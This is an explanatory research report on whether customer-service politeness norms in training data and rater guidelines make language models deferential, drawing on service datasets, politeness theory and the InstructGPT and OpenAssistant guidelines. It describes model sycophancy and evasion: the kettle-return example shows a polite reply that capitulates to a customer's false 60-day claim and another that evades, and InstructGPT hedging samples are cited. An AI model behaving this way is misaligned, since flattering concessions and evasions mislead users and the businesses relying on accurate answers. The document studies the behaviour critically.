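# Customer-service politeness norms as a source of deference and evasion in language models

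## Service politeness and how a model could learn it

Customer-service politeness is the set of manners that companies ask of employees who deal with the public. Staff apologize, acknowledge how the customer feels, avoid contradicting the customer and soften their refusals. Many companies put these manners into a service script, which gives staff set phrases and rules for speaking to customers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous amounts of human text and then from people's judgments of their replies. Their replies often sound like customer service, with quick apologies and thanks for the user's patience. Researchers have also found that models tend to agree with users who are wrong. Models may have picked up a habit of giving way along with the manners, though some parts of this explanation could be true while others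 are false.

### What companies ask of service workers

In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) sorted the replies of "wizards", people who play a customer-service chatbot from behind the scenes. Their scheme has affective strategies (apology, cheerfulness, empathy, gratitude) and objective ones, such as explaining a delay or passing the customer to a colleague. The sample lines express familiar sentiments, such as regret for the inconvenience and understanding of the customer's frustration.

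In *The Managed Heart*, the sociologist Hochschild (1983) describes the rules behind such lines. She sat in on classes at Delta Airlines' training center and interviewed flight attendants from several airlines. Delta's trainers told recruits to apologize even for mistakes that passengers had caused. They explained that a businessman might fly Delta many times a year, so "hundreds, maybe thousands of dollars ride on your courtesy."

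Flight attendants also had a script for acknowledging passengers' feelings. A United veteran remembered learning to answer every misfortune, from lost luggage to a steak that had run out, with "I know just how you feel." Attendants told Hochschild that the phrase helped convince passengers they had aimed their anger at the wrong person. Acknowledging feelings may also increase trust. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), a study of simulated IT support, draws on earlier work in which customers were more likely to trust an employee or company that met their emotional needs, particularly when the emotion seemed genuine.

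The rule against contradiction worked mostly through grammar. One trainer described a passenger who took the dessert from her neighbor's tray. The attendant said, "I notice this man's dessert is on your tray," which stated the fact without accusing her of taking it. Staff similarly replace a plain no with something else. One of the sample replies in Labat and colleagues, for example, admits that a problem is too difficult and offers a transfer to an employee. This gives the customer another place to seek help and lets the company keep the customer.

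None of this requires staff to accept what the customer says as true. Delta's own maxim was that "the passenger isn't always right, but he's never wrong," which rules out blaming him but doesn't require agreeing with him about the facts. A support agent who is sympathetic but never gets to the point is also doing the job badly. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025), a field experiment with an AI travel planner, reviews research on service language and reports that positive emotion and rapport matter, but that concrete wording also makes customers more satisfied than abstract wording does.

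Hochschild coined the term emotional labor for work in which people must induce or suppress feeling so that their outward manner produces the right state of mind in someone else. A flight attendant, for example, is supposed to produce a contented passenger. This takes effort, and workers sometimes stop making it. One attendant told an abusive passenger in her "prettiest voice" that she was sorry the woman was unhappy with the flight time and the service. A little later she tripped on purpose and spilled a Bloody Mary over the woman's white pants suit. A transcript of that flight would record the apology but not the attendant's opinion of the passenger. The apology also conceded nothing, since being sorry that someone is unhappy is not the same as agreeing with her.

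Airlines enforced these manners through their customers. Passengers wrote "orchid" letters of praise and "onion" letters of complaint, and supervisors used both to reward and punish staff. A United attendant also described twice-yearly survey results. The items the attendant listed covered whether staff had seemed sincere, eager to help and pleased with their jobs, but not whether passengers had received correct information.

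An American airline around 1980 is an extreme case of service politeness. Hochschild chose Delta partly for that reason, since it put great emphasis on service and its attendants had no union. The manners a company wants also depend on the purpose of the encounter. In a later chapter, *Between the Toe and the Heel*, she contrasts flight attendants with bill collectors, whose employers may want them to grimace and raise their voices. Companies want a soft voice when selling or delivering a service, but they may stop deferring to the customer when collecting money.

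### Face, and two ways of being polite

Linguists have a more general vocabulary for this. Face is the public self-image that people protect in conversation, an idea that the sociologist Erving Goffman brought into academic use. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, used politeness to explain why people in different languages and cultures construct their utterances in strikingly similar ways. Their theory divides face in two. Positive face is the wish for others' approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Contradicting people threatens their positive face; ordering, warning or advising them threatens their negative face. (Critics dispute how well the theory fits every culture.)

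Positive politeness shows approval, through compliments, interest and a search for common ground. Negative politeness avoids imposing, through hedges, indirect questions and apologies. Refusing a refund calls for both, because it tells customers who think they are entitled to one that they are wrong, and it stops them from doing what they want.

Some polite devices hide or distort information and others preserve it, and a language model could learn either kind. In politeness theory, pseudo-agreement and white lies save the listener's face by concealing what the speaker thinks or knows. Stating an unwelcome demand as a general rule ("returns close after 30 days") is also a polite device, but it keeps the information intact.

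Models seem to have learned a cautious kind of politeness. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) asked people and three models to write feedback on performances rated from zero to three hearts for quality. As the ratings rose, people used fewer hedges and other negative politeness strategies, but the models kept using them even for good news. Human evaluators nevertheless preferred the models' replies in 66% of trials. Such distant, careful courtesy is roughly what one would expect from a trained customer-service worker. But Zhao and Hawkins suspect that it comes from training that stresses avoiding harm, and their comparison of finished models with people could not separate that cause from a service influence.

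In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used face theory to measure misplaced deference. They define social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's face, and they measure five behaviors. Reassuring the user without criticism and endorsing the user's conduct protect positive face. Using indirect language, making suggestions that change nothing in the user's situation, and accepting the user's framing protect negative face. On about 3,000 open-ended requests for personal advice, eight models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies (compared with 22% of human answers), used indirect language in 87% (compared with 20%), and accepted the user's framing in 90% (compared with 60%).

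### Four replies about a return window

In this report, *deference* means giving a person's claim or wish more weight than the evidence or the rules warrant. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user instead of being accurate or giving sound advice. *Capitulation* is a single instance of a model dropping a correct answer or a valid rule because the user objects without offering new evidence. *Evasion* is failing to answer an answerable question, through deflection, vagueness, heavy hedging or a stock refusal.

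Researchers use the word sycophancy in different ways. In the literature that *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reviews, it covers agreeing with false claims, endorsing users' behavior in personal quarrels, supporting their politics and failing to question how they frame a problem. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats it as a boundary failure, in which otherwise welcome accommodation starts to damage the integrity of what the model asserts. That description fits service work, where some accommodation is part of the job.

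Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days. A customer asks on day 45 to return a kettle and insists that the window is 60 days. The policy page and the order confirmation both give 30 days. Here are four possible replies.

| Manner and substance | Reply |
|---|---|
| Polite and firm | "I'm sorry, I can see why this is frustrating. Our return window is 30 days and your order arrived 45 days ago, so I can't refund it. If the kettle is faulty, the warranty still covers it, and I can open a claim now." |
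| Polite and capitulating | "I'm so sorry for the confusion, and thank you for pointing that out! You're right, the window is 60 days. I'll start your refund." |
| Polite and evasive | "I completely understand how important this is to you. Eligibility for returns can depend on several factors. Please see our policy page for details!" |
| Blunt and firm | "No. The window is 30 days. You are on day 45." |

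The polite, firm reply and the blunt one give the same answer. The three polite replies sound alike, and they leave the customer with a refusal, a refund and nothing at all. (A blunt capitulation is possible too: "Fine. 60 days. Send it back.")

Changing an answer or granting a late refund isn't always capitulation. If the customer produces a receipt that promises 60 days, an agent that changes its answer is responding to evidence. If the shop lets its agents make exceptions, a refund on day 45 can be ordinary goodwill, provided that the reply doesn't also say the window is 60 days. When an agent refuses a refund, any alternative it offers has to exist. A bot that invents a warranty to soften a refusal is still giving the customer false information.

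Experiments have varied manner and substance separately. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compared a chatbot that affirmed users' views with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, with one that challenged them. All the chatbots had identical instructions on tone and style. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) instead changed the manner and tried to keep the verdict the same. They took top comments that blamed the asker from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them in more receptive language, with more acknowledgment of the asker's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher on standard indicators of social sycophancy, including three from Cheng's team.

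This changes how to interpret the high rates of validation and indirect language in models. Cheng and colleagues note that these two behaviors concern expression, while the other three concern content. A reply can show both and still tell the customer that the window is 30 days. Their result on moral endorsement is better evidence that replies lose substance. When the crowd on the same Reddit forum had judged the asker to be in the wrong, the models sided with the asker in 42% of cases on average.

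### Where the manners could get in

A chatbot could learn service norms at any of its several stages of training. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes the usual order of these stages.

*Pretraining* comes first. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large corpus, by adjusting its parameters Θ to maximize

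L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ),

where uᵢ is a token and the k tokens before it are the context. If apologies usually follow complaints in the corpus, then assigning a high probability to an apology after a complaint raises this sum. Whether the apology was sincere or deserved does not enter the formula. The product is a base model, which continues text competently but makes a poor assistant.

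In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers train the base model to reproduce example replies to prompts. The people who write those examples often follow rater guidelines, written instructions that people also use to grade replies. Companies can use SFT to give a customer-service bot a consistent tone, and van Duijn and colleagues mention "empathetic and formal" and "witty and casual" as options.

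In *preference training*, raters choose between replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A variant called direct preference optimization trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and some developers use a stronger AI to make the comparisons. The airline's orchids and onions are a fair analogy and share a weakness with this training, since a customer can be pleased without being correctly informed.

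A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a business or developer gives a deployed model before the user's first message, and it involves no training. A company that uses a language model to answer its customers can paste its service script into the system prompt almost word for word.

### Three links

The claim that service norms make models deferential needs three things to hold.

A model can learn service norms in training only if they are present in the dialogues, the rater guidelines or the raters' choices. Anyone with access to those materials can check this by reading them, and at least some raters have worked under instructions to picture a customer assistant. But the presence of these norms alone is weak evidence that they shaped the model's behavior, because service dialogues may be a tiny share of a corpus of trillions of tokens, and later training may overwrite what the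 model learned from them.

Training also has to transfer the norms into the model's behavior. Researchers could test this by comparing models that differ only in the service material they were trained on. Call-center-style apologies from a finished model are weaker evidence, because apologies are common outside call centers.

Finally, the transfer has to change the substance of a model's answers as well as their tone. A model that has learned to say "I'm so sorry for the confusion" must also become more likely to change 30 days to 60. This could plausibly happen because, in many service dialogues, a complaint leads to an apology and then a refund. The human agent may have had a reason for the refund that isn't in the text, such as a note on the account or a manager's permission. A model trained on such dialogues could learn the sequence without the reason. This is a conjecture, and service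 dialogues could also have the opposite effect, since agents often refuse requests politely and those conversations would teach a model to stay polite without giving in.

The hypothesis is attractive mostly because of models' tone, which bears on presence and perhaps on transfer. The practical harm would come from a change in substance, and a polite tone is not evidence of that change.

### Rival explanations

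Models could defer to users for a reason unrelated to service work, which is that people may like agreement. Raters would then reward it under any guidelines, including ones that never mention customers, and preference training would increase deference on poems and politics as much as on refunds. Cheng and colleagues found that preference datasets do reward socially sycophantic replies, which is consistent with this explanation. But raters may be responding partly to manner. When Isley and colleagues showed 200 people pairs of replies with the same unwelcome verdict, the more receptive version scored 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale for human-written comments and 0.13 points higher for model-written ones. The preference held even among participants who thought the asker was in the wrong. So a rater who picks the nicer reply does not necessarily prefer the more agreeable conclusion,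 although a reward model might learn to reward both if they often occur together.

Models may instead learn deference from human text of every sort. People everywhere tell white lies to protect each other's face, and if Brown and Levinson are right about the parallels between languages, such habits would appear in almost any corpus. This account predicts that a base model defers before anyone has fine-tuned it or rated its replies, and that removing service dialogues from the corpus would make little difference. It does not easily explain the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured between models and people. But their human answers came from people giving advice, who can be brusque, and the gap might be considerably smaller if models were compared with professional support agents.

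The simplest explanation for the deference is the deploying company's prompt. If this is right, the same model should defer under one company's instructions but not under another's, and the deference should disappear when the prompt is removed. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) gives this explanation some support. The study borrows a model of human politeness in which a speaker weighs being informative, making the listener feel good and appearing to care about both. When the system prompt described an assistant that wants to make someone feel good rather than inform them, every family of models shifted to putting a lot of weight on appearing kind and little on informing the listener or actually making them feel better. A prompt can evidently cause this shift without retraining, but that doesn't explain deference in a model that has no such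 prompt.

Unlike these rivals, the service hypothesis predicts that removing service dialogues from the training data, or service language from the guidelines, would reduce capitulation over refunds and complaints more than it reduces flattery about poems. It also predicts that models will capitulate more often when a conversation merely looks like a service encounter, with an order number and an annoyed customer, even if the prompt doesn't mention tone. The example of the bill collector suggests another test. A model that has learned commercial manners should give way more easily over a return than over an overdue invoice, even if the customer is equally wrong and equally angry in both cases. A general tendency to agree would not explain this difference.

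## Customer-service conversations in training data

Companies hold enormous numbers of customer-service conversations but publish very few. *Towards Automated Customer Support* (2018) described data for training a support chatbot as very scarce because companies keep the conversations in proprietary systems. Researchers have worked around this by collecting customers' public complaints and paying people to act out service encounters.

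### Complaints in public

The best-known public collection of real exchanges is Customer Support on Twitter, hosted on the data-sharing site Kaggle. *Evaluating Empathetic Chatbots in Customer Service Settings* (2021) reports that it contains over 2.8 million tweets and replies, including exchanges with Delta, Apple and British Airways. *Linguistic Elements of Engaging Customer Service Discourse on Social Media* (2022) used about two million tweets from 789,000 conversations between customers and 108 brands.

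The agents in these conversations worked for the brands, and their replies show most of the manners Hochschild described. In *customer support on twitter conversation*, a dataset that groups such tweets into conversations, a customer accused Wells Fargo of a crime against elderly people. Like the flight attendant, the agent apologized without conceding anything, writing "I'm sorry you feel this way about us," and asked for a phone number by private message.

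Some replies placate the customer without answering the question. A Citibank agent quoted a $10 fee for notary services, and the customer objected that a branch had just said the bank notarizes only its own documents. The agent answered, "I certainly understand the frustration," and offered a phone call, without saying which information was correct. The customer refused to listen to more "standard BS." Other agents refuse requests plainly. Nike's support account told a customer that merging two accounts "isn't an option as of now" and didn't apologize.

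Public tweets often don't show how a dispute ends, because agents move the case to private messages before deciding anything. The Apple conversations examined in *Towards Automated Customer Support* averaged 2.6 turns, and most ended after a single reply from the company. A model trained on such exchanges would get many examples of apologies and redirections but few of refunds, so it would have more opportunity to learn to deflect than to give in.

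### Conversations made to order

The acted conversations are smaller in number, but their makers published what they told the people playing the agent.

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of 10,438 dialogues written by 1,249 crowdworkers. Some workers played tourists in Cambridge, and others played a clerk at an information center who could search a database of hotels, restaurants and trains. The clerk's job was to provide the information the tourist wanted, and the paper mentions no rule about manners. Clerks had to disappoint some tourists, because the researchers had given them requests that nothing in the database could satisfy. But these tourists' instructions included a fallback, such as British food if there was no suitable Australasian restaurant, so they had little reason to argue.

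*Taskmaster-1* (Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues, 2019) contains 13,215 dialogues about errands such as ordering pizza and booking movie tickets. In 5,507 of them, a hired agent typed the assistant's lines and a computer voice read them to a crowdworker. The agents had two hours of training, which covered uncooperative users, and their sample instructions list details to collect and confirm. A single crowdworker wrote both sides of each of the other 7,708. In one of these, the assistant says "I'm sorry" four times while reporting that screenings have sold out, and keeps offering another film or theater. The sample instructions for writing movie bookings don't ask for apologies, so the worker evidently supplied them from a general idea of how assistants talk. Service norms can therefore enter training data even when no written rule requires them.

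*Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (ABCD; Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the closest imitation of a call center, with 10,042 chats set at a fictitious online retailer. To play an agent, crowdworkers had to score at least 80% on a 20-question quiz, and a fifth passed. Some who had worked in customer service said they felt as if they were back at the office.

ABCD's agents followed a manual. If a customer complained about an unknown service on the account, the agent looked up the account, asked how the customer had heard about the service and pressed a button called "Ask the Oracle," which showed whether the customer was right. If so, the agent removed the service and could refund $40. If the customer was wrong and had seen the story in the news, the agent was supposed to "let them know nicely that they must have misunderstood." That page of the manual ends with "If nothing works, just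 apologize and end the conversation."

This manual asks for the polite and firm reply, but agents in a hurry often skipped the policy and considered only what the customer wanted. Chen and colleagues therefore added a $1.00 bonus to the $1.50 fee for each chat if the agent correctly identified the customer's intent, which forced agents to look up the relevant guideline. The hurried agents deferred to customers because it was quicker, not necessarily because anyone had told them to be nice.

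Researchers have also deliberately trained dialogue systems to be polite. *Can You be More Social?* (2020) drew on the politeness and positivity in human service representatives' replies to build an agent with adjustable levels of both. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, instead used film scripts and a politeness classifier trained on requests from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. One of their systems blended a dialogue model with a second model that was trained only on polite lines and did not take the conversation as input. Its replies became more polite but less relevant. Two other systems learned politeness together with the dialogue and became more polite without losing relevance. So a model can learn politeness from sources other than service work, and whether that politeness displaces content can depend on how developers add it.

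### The share in open and closed models

These four collections are tiny by pretraining standards. With the two-million-tweet version of the Twitter data, they hold a little over 40 million words, about nine-tenths of them in tweets. They would make up less than 0.01% of a one-trillion-token corpus. The web also contains a lot of unlabeled service text, such as help forums and companies' replies to reviews, so the total share of service text is surely larger. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses far fewer examples, so a small dataset can matter more there. All of ABCD would make up 1% of a mixture of a million examples.

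Outsiders could count the customer-service dialogue in the training data of a few open models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that the developers of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 have released their training data and a copy of the model from each stage. However, Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining corpus is not public, so outsiders cannot determine the share of service dialogue at that stage. Yang and colleagues scored the training datasets for sycophancy, which doesn't measure how much service dialogue they contain. Measuring that would require classifying individual examples, because dataset names alone would miss cases such as a user asking a chatbot to draft a reply to an angry customer.

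Much less is known about closed models, whose developers don't publish full lists of their training data. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer licensed call-center transcripts, hired contractors to write service dialogues, or did neither.

### How fine-tuning copies a register

A register is the style of language that belongs to a situation, such as a call center or a courtroom. SFT copies it token by token. For a prompt x and an example reply made up of tokens y₁, …, y_T, training adjusts the parameters Θ to minimize the loss

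L(Θ) = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; Θ),

where t runs from 1 to T. This is the pretraining objective with its sign reversed, except that developers usually count only the tokens of the reply and not those of the prompt. Every token in the reply has the same weight. If the example is "I'm sorry, our return window is 30 days," the penalty for giving "sorry" a low probability is the same as the penalty for giving "30" that probability, although only a mistake about the second would cost the shop money.

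A stock opening is quick to learn because every example that contains it pushes the model in the same direction. Suppose that a fraction q of the example replies begin with "I'm sorry" and that the model currently gives this opening a probability p. In a simplified model where the opening has a single adjustable score z, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the average loss on that choice is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

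and its slope with respect to z is p − q. Each update therefore raises the score in proportion to q − p, and the pushing stops when p equals q.

If q is 60%, p starts at 1% and the step size is 1, p reaches about 45% after ten updates. A detail that occurs in one reply in a thousand receives an average push of at most 0.001 per update, compared with 0.59 for the opening at the start. Details also conflict. If one shop's return window is 30 days and another's is 14, the updates partly cancel until the model learns to read the right number from the prompt, which it doesn't need to do for "I'm sorry for the inconvenience."

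The same arithmetic makes the earlier conjecture about refunds more precise. Suppose 70% of the complaints in a dataset end in a refund, and nothing in the text distinguishes them from the other 30%. A model minimizes its loss by giving a refund a 70% probability after every complaint. If the deployed system always picks the most probable continuation, it will grant a refund every time. Training on ABCD's conversations alone could cause this problem, because the Oracle's verdict comes from the agent's dashboard, not from anything the customer says. Keeping the manual and the button presses in the examples would teach the model to check before granting a refund.

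An apology can also affect the words after it, because a model predicts each token from the tokens before it. If apologies in the training examples usually lead to concessions, a model that has started with an apology is more likely to concede. Polite refusals, such as the Taskmaster conversation about sold-out films, have the opposite effect, so the result depends on the mix of examples as well as on how much of the training data is customer service.

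### Service replies written by GPT-4o

Developers who can't get real transcripts can have a language model write them. *RESPONSible Service* (de Bigontina, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate 4,000 exchanges, with 1,000 each for clarity, friendliness, empathy and politeness. Each has a customer's request and two replies of about 30 words, the second meant to show more of the chosen style. The final prompt left the styles undefined because definitions had led GPT-4o to exaggerate a single feature. For instance, when the definition of clarity mentioned avoiding technical words, GPT-4o wrote technobabble for the unclear replies.

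The replies read like a customer-service script. In the 1,000 more polite replies, "kindly" occurs 580 times, "sincerely" 542 times, "apologize" 381 times and "inconvenience" 342 times. Common words in the more empathetic replies include "truly" (410 times) and "sorry" (364 times).

Without human transcripts for comparison, De Bigontina compared these with published findings on human agents. Many patterns matched, such as the informal greetings and frequent exclamation marks in the friendly replies. But human agents don't all share one style. Friginal's study of call centers, which the thesis cites, found that agents in the Philippines used phrases such as "I apologize for the inconvenience" more often than agents in the United States.

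Empathy matched the earlier call-center research less well. That research found that customers valued signs that the agent had understood their particular problem, while general expressions of sympathy often seemed insincere. GPT-4o's empathetic replies repeated more of the customer's words than the other styles did, but were very slightly less similar to the request in meaning (0.54 compared with 0.55 on a similarity score). The problem is clearer in a sample exchange about an unexpected charge. The plainer reply offers to "find out what's going on." The more empathetic reply includes an apology ("truly sorry for any stress") and a promise to resolve the issue quickly, but no offer to check whether the charge is correct.

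One pair of replies can't establish a tendency, and GPT-4o had no account or policy to consult. Still, because the dataset lacks policies, a model trained on it could learn how to sound sorry but would learn little about when to refuse.

### From one model to the next

Knowledge distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's replies, using the same loss as before. If the larger model opens 40% of its replies with an apology, training moves the smaller one toward the same rate, regardless of how often human agents apologize.

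Filtering can raise that figure. Suppose developers discard weak examples before training, and the judges favor a courteous tone, so they keep 90% of the apologetic replies but only 60% of the others. The apologetic share rises from 40% to 50%. If the new model then writes examples for a third model, and they go through the same filter, the share reaches 60%. These figures are hypothetical, and a filter that penalized needless apologies would lower the share.

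De Bigontina also ran a small test of whether GPT-4o's manner would transfer to a much smaller model, Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct. The test used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to turn the plainer replies into the more styled ones, with 800 examples per style. After training, its rewrites were no closer to GPT-4o's than before. But the training used each example only once, in batches of 256, so the model received only about three updates, far too few to show that the manner doesn't transfer.

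A further round of direct preference optimization, with about 100 updates and GPT-4o's replies as the preferred ones, had more effect. With the labels hidden, de Bigontina judged the model's rewrite to be the more strongly styled reply 47% of the time on average, compared with 22% for the untrained model. This is weak evidence of transfer, because it comes from one annotator who judged 25 rewrites for each style and training method. The untrained model also scored 60% when given a differently worded prompt, which suggests that it could already produce the style and mostly needed a suitable prompt.

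If a model can pick up a service manner from another model's replies, the manner's origin is harder to trace. An open model could acquire a call-center tone from a closed model's answers about cooking or code, and a search of its training data for service dialogues would find nothing. Removing service dialogues would also be a less informative test, since the generated replies would still contain the manner. A better experiment would be to train two copies of a base model on the same generated replies, with the service phrases removed from one set, and compare how often each copy gives in to a customer who is wrong about the return deadline.

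## What raters and writers were told to reward

Developers can also explicitly ask for a service manner in their rater guidelines. The clearest documented case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors wrote example replies and ranked the models' outputs, and OpenAI trained the models on both. The contractors saw the phrase "customer assistant" in a rule for close calls and in a yes-or-no question.

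### A rule for close calls

For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked raters to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. In borderline cases, raters had to consider "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help with the task.

This question puts the rater in the position of Hochschild's passengers writing their orchid and onion letters. It doesn't specify what the customer values. A customer deciding whether to open the kettle box would rather hear the true return deadline, but one who has already missed it might prefer to hear that it hasn't passed.

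The rest of the guidelines favor giving the true deadline. OpenAI told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness for most tasks. In its example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A good reply refutes the premise, and OpenAI specifically rejected "It's not totally clear", which rules out evasion as well as agreement. The examples of helpful behavior include writing clearly, answering the question the user meant to ask and not rambling. None involves apologizing or placating, and the guidelines list kindness and respect under harmlessness.

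Of the four replies about the kettle, a rater who knows the shop's policy should rank the one that gives in below both firm ones, because it states a false deadline. If the firm replies were equally helpful, the rater would probably choose the courteous one on the customer-assistant question. The service norm would then affect the manner of the top-ranked reply but not its refusal.

As an exception to these rules, OpenAI told raters to prefer a much more helpful output if it was only slightly less truthful and the task wasn't in a high-stakes area such as medicine, law or loan applications. A question about returning a kettle is not high stakes. Telling the customer that the return window is twice its real length would be more than a slight error, but a reply that solved the customer's problem and added a small untruth, such as "lots of people misread that page," could be preferred under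 this exception.

### A question about every output

Raters also scored each output from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered a set of yes-or-no questions. One was whether the output was "Inappropriate for customer assistant." Others covered sexual content, violence, harmful advice and moral judgment.

OpenAI measured harm with the customer-assistant question, which gave raters a definite setting to imagine. Earlier in the project, OpenAI had asked them whether an output was potentially harmful, but this required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

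Raters judged whether many kinds of text were suitable for a customer assistant. Chat made up only 8.4% of the prompts in the comparison data, while 45.6% asked the model to generate something, such as a story. A screenshot of the interface shows the question about customer assistants beside a summary of a news article. Applying this workplace standard to writing that involved no customer is one way service norms could spread beyond service conversations. But much of what makes a reply unsuitable for a customer assistant, such as insults or obscenity, would also make it unsuitable for a librarian.

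OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced its preference-trained models, reports that raters judged them more appropriate for a customer assistant than GPT-3. The models showed no significant improvement on the other harm questions, because sexual, violent or abusive outputs were as rare from GPT-3 as from the new models. GPT-3 already scored 0.81 out of 1 on customer-assistant appropriateness, so there was limited room for improvement.

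A model can become more appropriate for a customer assistant without becoming more deferential. GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-traveling frog, it produced three more writing assignments. A rater could reasonably find that response inappropriate for a customer assistant, and a model that wrote the story would score better.

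The reward model learned from the raters' rankings, not their yes-or-no answers. But in the interface, raters answered the questions about each output before they ranked the outputs, so they may still have been thinking of a customer assistant when they ranked. How often this happened is uncertain, because OpenAI changed the questions and the guidelines during the project.

### Helpfulness first during training

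The strict rules about truth applied to evaluations of the finished models. When raters labeled the training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user above both truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explain that doing otherwise would have required difficult design decisions, including when a model should refuse, which they left to later work.

This order is more favorable to the capitulating reply about the kettle, because that reply gives the customer what he asked for. A rater might still reject it, since a refund that the shop later cancels doesn't help anyone. But raters couldn't see where a reply would appear. Someone who sees only the conversation, without the policy page, can't tell whether the customer or the bot is right about the 60 days, and may well prefer the more obliging reply.

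The published results don't show whether putting helpfulness first made the models less truthful. OpenAI compared the models on tasks such as summarizing, where the output should contain only information from the supplied text. GPT-3 made things up in 41.4% of cases, the model with only supervised fine-tuning in 7.8%, and InstructGPT, which also had preference training, in 17.2%. But on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, InstructGPT scored higher than the model without preference training, 0.413 to 0.206. Raters who put helpfulness first might have favored summaries with invented details because they looked more complete. Testing that explanation would require training a second model under the opposite priority, which OpenAI did not do.

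### Socks, pumpkins and respect on request

Two sample replies show InstructGPT deferring and hedging. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model replied that there were many theories, attributed some to experts and concluded that the importance was up to each individual. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the weight of the cannonball.

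Ouyang and colleagues think the model accepted the premise about socks because few training prompts contained false premises, a cause unrelated to manners. They suspect their own guidelines contributed to the hedging about the pumpkin, because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning modesty about what one knows. Raters may therefore have preferred outputs that hedged, and the reward model would have learned this preference.

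The service hypothesis depends on this kind of chain, in which a written instruction shapes the ratings and the ratings shape a habit in the finished model. But the instruction here was about uncertainty, not customers, and the researchers only suspect that it explains the habit. They also chose these prompts to illustrate the mistakes and didn't measure how common the mistakes were.

Another of their tests is relevant to whether InstructGPT had become courteous by default. The researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive, and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the continuations. They repeated this with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and again with one to be as biased and offensive as possible. These are the largest models' average scores, where lower is less toxic.

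| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. It was less toxic when the prompt asked for respect and considerably more toxic when the prompt asked for offense. If training had instilled a deep service manner, InstructGPT should have been less toxic in all three cases. The pattern fits the rival explanation that manners come mostly from the prompt. This evidence is limited, because continuing someone else's sentence is very different from answering a customer, and avoiding toxic language is only a small part of politeness.

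### Separating the guidelines from the raters

The effect of raters' own tastes is hard to separate from the effect of the guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues recruited a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. The models had evidently learned something that raters in general liked, not just the tastes of 40 particular people. But the second group came from the same vendors, and the result can't show whether people would have liked the same outputs under guidelines that never mentioned a customer assistant.

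The researchers called for more study of how different instructions and interfaces affect the data and the resulting model. One such experiment would give two groups of raters the same outputs and the same rules about truth. For close calls, one group would imagine a customer assistant and the other a reference librarian. Researchers would then train a reward model on each group's rankings, train a language model with each reward model, and count how often each language model accepts a user's wrong claim about a return deadline. If the two accept it equally often, the words "customer assistant" don't explain this behavior.

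A cheaper version of the study would collect the rankings without training models on them. If the two groups rank the outputs in nearly the same order, there is little difference for models to learn. If they disagree, a customer-assistant group that preferred warmer versions of the same answer would support the claim about tone, while one that preferred false concessions would support the claim about substance.

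### OpenAssistant's rules for volunteers

OpenAssistant was an open project, organized by the nonprofit LAION, in which volunteers wrote and graded conversations for training an assistant. The first rule for writing replies in LAION's *Guidelines* was to stay polite and respectful "even when not given the same courtesy," a standard familiar in customer service. The next was to use a friendly and approachable tone, unless the user wanted something else.

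Volunteers had to present only information that credible sources supported, and warn users about anything unverified. They could not hide facts to favor a particular story, or dodge a question unless answering it would break another rule. When ranking replies, they had to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first. A reply that admitted to not knowing the answer belonged below a correct reply but above an incorrect one, so a bot that says it can't find a shop's return policy should rank above one that cheerfully confirms the wrong deadline.

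LAION also told volunteers that if a user asked for the assistant's opinion, the reply had to present at least two common viewpoints without adopting any of them. If the user kept pressing, the reply had to explain that the assistant has no personal opinions. This teaches a model to keep its position politely, but LAION gave no similar rule for users who keep insisting on a false fact.

Some of the rules could have encouraged hedging for reasons unrelated to courtesy. On medicine, law and other risky subjects, volunteers had to mention the dangers, remind users that a language model can be wrong and advise them to get a professional's opinion before acting. Rankers had to penalize replies that lacked adequate warnings, but also replies that buried the requested information under superfluous detail.

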